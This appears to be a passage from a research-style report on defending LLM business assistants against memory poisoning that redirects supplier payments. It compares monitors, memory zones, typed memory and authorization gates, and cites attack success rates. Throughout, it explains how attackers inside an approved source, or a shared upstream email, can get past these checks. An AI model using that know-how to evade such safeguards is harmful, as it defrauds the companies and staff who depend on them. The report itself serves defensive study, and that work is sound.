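| 4471, copied from the message into the register | mailbox and supplier register | pays | pays, unless the system detects the shared source |

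The rule treats the fraud and the genuine change the same way, as it should when the messages look alike. In *Position*, the source of the help-desk example about Bob, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined 45 attack tasks from two agent benchmarks and found a plausible legitimate reason for every one. One task changed the recipient of a recurring payment, which a user might well want after a billing change. A company can't ban changes like this, but it can require better authority for them.

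The supplier register in the table is a system of record, the company's official source for a piece of information. In the strongest version of this check, the assistant doesn't supply the account number. It asks the payment system to pay Hartwell for a particular invoice, and the payment system looks up the account in the register. A false number in memory then can't redirect the money, whatever its label. The attacker would have to get the register changed, so the company must protect the process for changing it and not let the assistant update bank details from its own memory.

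#### What counts as independent

Louck requires independent principals to have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains, and share no upstream source of data. His example of an independent pair is a company's internal register and a confirmation from a bank. Two connections to the same vendor would not count.

He tested a monitor that counts principals from the same domain only once. Attacks that compromised two principals in the same domain succeeded 67% of the time against a simple count and never against this monitor. But the check is only as reliable as the company's information about who depends on whom. The case in the last row of the table would defeat a check that compares only domains, because the mailbox and the register belong to different organisations but both account numbers come from the same email.

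The system therefore has to track where the information behind each confirmation came from. The register adds evidence if a member of staff changed it after phoning Hartwell on a number from last year's contract, but not if they copied the number from the March message. The company could store the verification method with each account and have the monitor count only accounts verified outside the mailbox.

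The clerk's approval has the same weakness. Louck's authorisation shows that the right user approved a payment to 4471, but the clerk may know that number only because the assistant displayed it. In that case, the approval prevents later changes to the payee but doesn't show that the payee is right. The prompt should at least show that the account is new, give the previous one, and tell the clerk to call a contact whose phone number came from another source.

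Approvals can also lose their context. Suppose the clerk approves the new account and then writes that nobody should pay it until Hartwell's finance manager has called back. If the system condenses a long session and drops the second message, the approval is still a genuine instruction from the right person. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) requires the complete sequence of the user's messages, in order, before an action goes ahead. Its gate blocks the action if any message is replayed, out of order or missing, which checking only who sent each message would not catch.

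#### How many confirmations people must handle

Confirmations protect the company only if people take them seriously. If each of the company's 1,000 suppliers sends one invoice a month, confirming every payment would mean 12,000 requests a year, almost all for accounts that haven't changed. Confirming only account changes would mean about one call a week, as estimated earlier, plus one for each new supplier.

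To do this, the system needs a record of which accounts someone has already verified. Louck's user authorisations work only once, so they can't serve as that record, but the supplier register can. After a clerk verifies Hartwell's account, the register and the mailbox both support it, and later payments can go ahead automatically.

Louck recommends requiring two principals for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments and changes to access rights, and a fresh user authorisation for the highest-risk actions. Many companies will not have three independent sources for a small supplier's account, so requiring three would often mean asking the user. Louck doesn't know how often two sources exist in practice and leaves that question to future work.

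### Memory zones and typed records

Ma and colleagues separate memory from authority by dividing the agent's memory into three zones. The policy zone holds fixed rules written by the user. The trusted zone holds facts that the user has accepted or that the system has checked against approved tools or official sources. The untrusted zone holds claims from outside, together with their sources.

Four processes use these zones. An observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't act on the outside world. A planner and an executor do the user's tasks using only the policy and trusted zones. A gatekeeper checks untrusted claims against those two zones, and only the gatekeeper can promote a claim. This prevents any single process from both reading an attacker's text and acting on the outside world.

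Ma and colleagues ran 480 trials across four language models, with attacks that redirected information or added hidden recipients. The attacks succeeded in 372 trials against ordinary OpenClaw and in 6 against ZoneClaw. ZoneClaw completed the user's task in 458 trials. Attackers who knew about the defence failed in all 30 further trials. The tests also included harmless facts that the agent was supposed to remember, so a system couldn't do well just by rejecting everything new.

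If the record for 2085 is in the trusted zone and Hartwell's messages enter the untrusted one, the gatekeeper should hold back the claim about 4471. The executor would then pay the old account. This stops the fraud. But if Hartwell really had changed accounts, the executor wouldn't see the pending notice either and might pay a closed account. The gatekeeper would need to alert the clerk when an important claim conflicts with a trusted one.

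ZoneClaw's results do not cover an attacker inside an approved source. Ma and colleagues assume that the memory starts clean and that the attacker can write only external content. If the company tells the gatekeeper to accept Hartwell's mailbox as an official source for Hartwell's bank details, the attacker's message can pass the check. Four processes probably also need more model calls than one, which matters for an assistant that handles thousands of routine messages.

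Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, use typed memory, in which each trusted record must fit a fixed format. They study attacks that spread when one agent stores malicious text, reads it again later and passes it to other agents. Summaries, notes by the language model, tool output and outside content first go into a candidate store, which the agent doesn't load automatically. A program outside the model moves a candidate c into trusted memory only if it passes this test:

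Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

The record must have an approved format, source and scope. Its authority must not exceed A_max, and its lifetime must not exceed T_max. The format cannot hold commands, new permissions or free-form instructions about future behaviour. After the model reads untrusted content, a second layer blocks risky actions or asks for approval.

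A false record with the fields "Hartwell", "payment account" and "4471" would fit a supplier format as well as the true record does. If it came from an approved mailbox, it would pass the source check too. The authority cap could still stop it, if the developer decides that trusted memory may hold delivery dates and prices but never payees. The assistant would then have to get account numbers from the register, as in the repair above.

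Zha and Wang report that their full set of defences blocked every attack chain they demonstrated on one agent framework, without disrupting legitimate work. They give no success rates for this evaluation and are withholding measurements of added delay until the affected developers have had time to respond. Their evidence is much weaker than ZoneClaw's 480 trials. Zha and Wang acknowledge that typed memory may be less expressive. A supplier's note that it will accept late payment in August because its office is closed may not fit any field, so the assistant would lose it or keep it only as a candidate.

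### Answers that trigger no action

Every rule so far controls actions, but a false record can also do harm through an answer. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant for Hartwell's account number and then enters the payment on the bank's website. The assistant has only answered a question, so TMA-NM's gate never runs. Louck reports that false memories strongly affected answers under all the defences he tested, including his own, and he excludes this problem from the scheme's guarantee.

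TMA-NM shows where untrusted information came from when it appears in an answer. That would warn the clerk about a stranger's email, but the record from Hartwell's mailbox would appear as trusted. For bank details, the assistant should also show whether anyone has verified them outside the mailbox, or refer the clerk to the register. Hartwell's eleven smaller falsehoods would still affect answers about due dates and similar details, because few companies would pay staff to verify every one.

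Karunanidhi's untested quota on untrusted records would act before the model writes an answer. In his main experiment, a quota of one would have kept out two of the three false records per question, though the remaining one could still have misled the model.

When all of Hartwell's records are labelled internal, a quota on untrusted records doesn't count any of them. The company could instead limit how many records come from Hartwell's mailbox, whatever their label. That would stop the attacker from filling the context with reminders, but the attacker needs only one reminder in the context.
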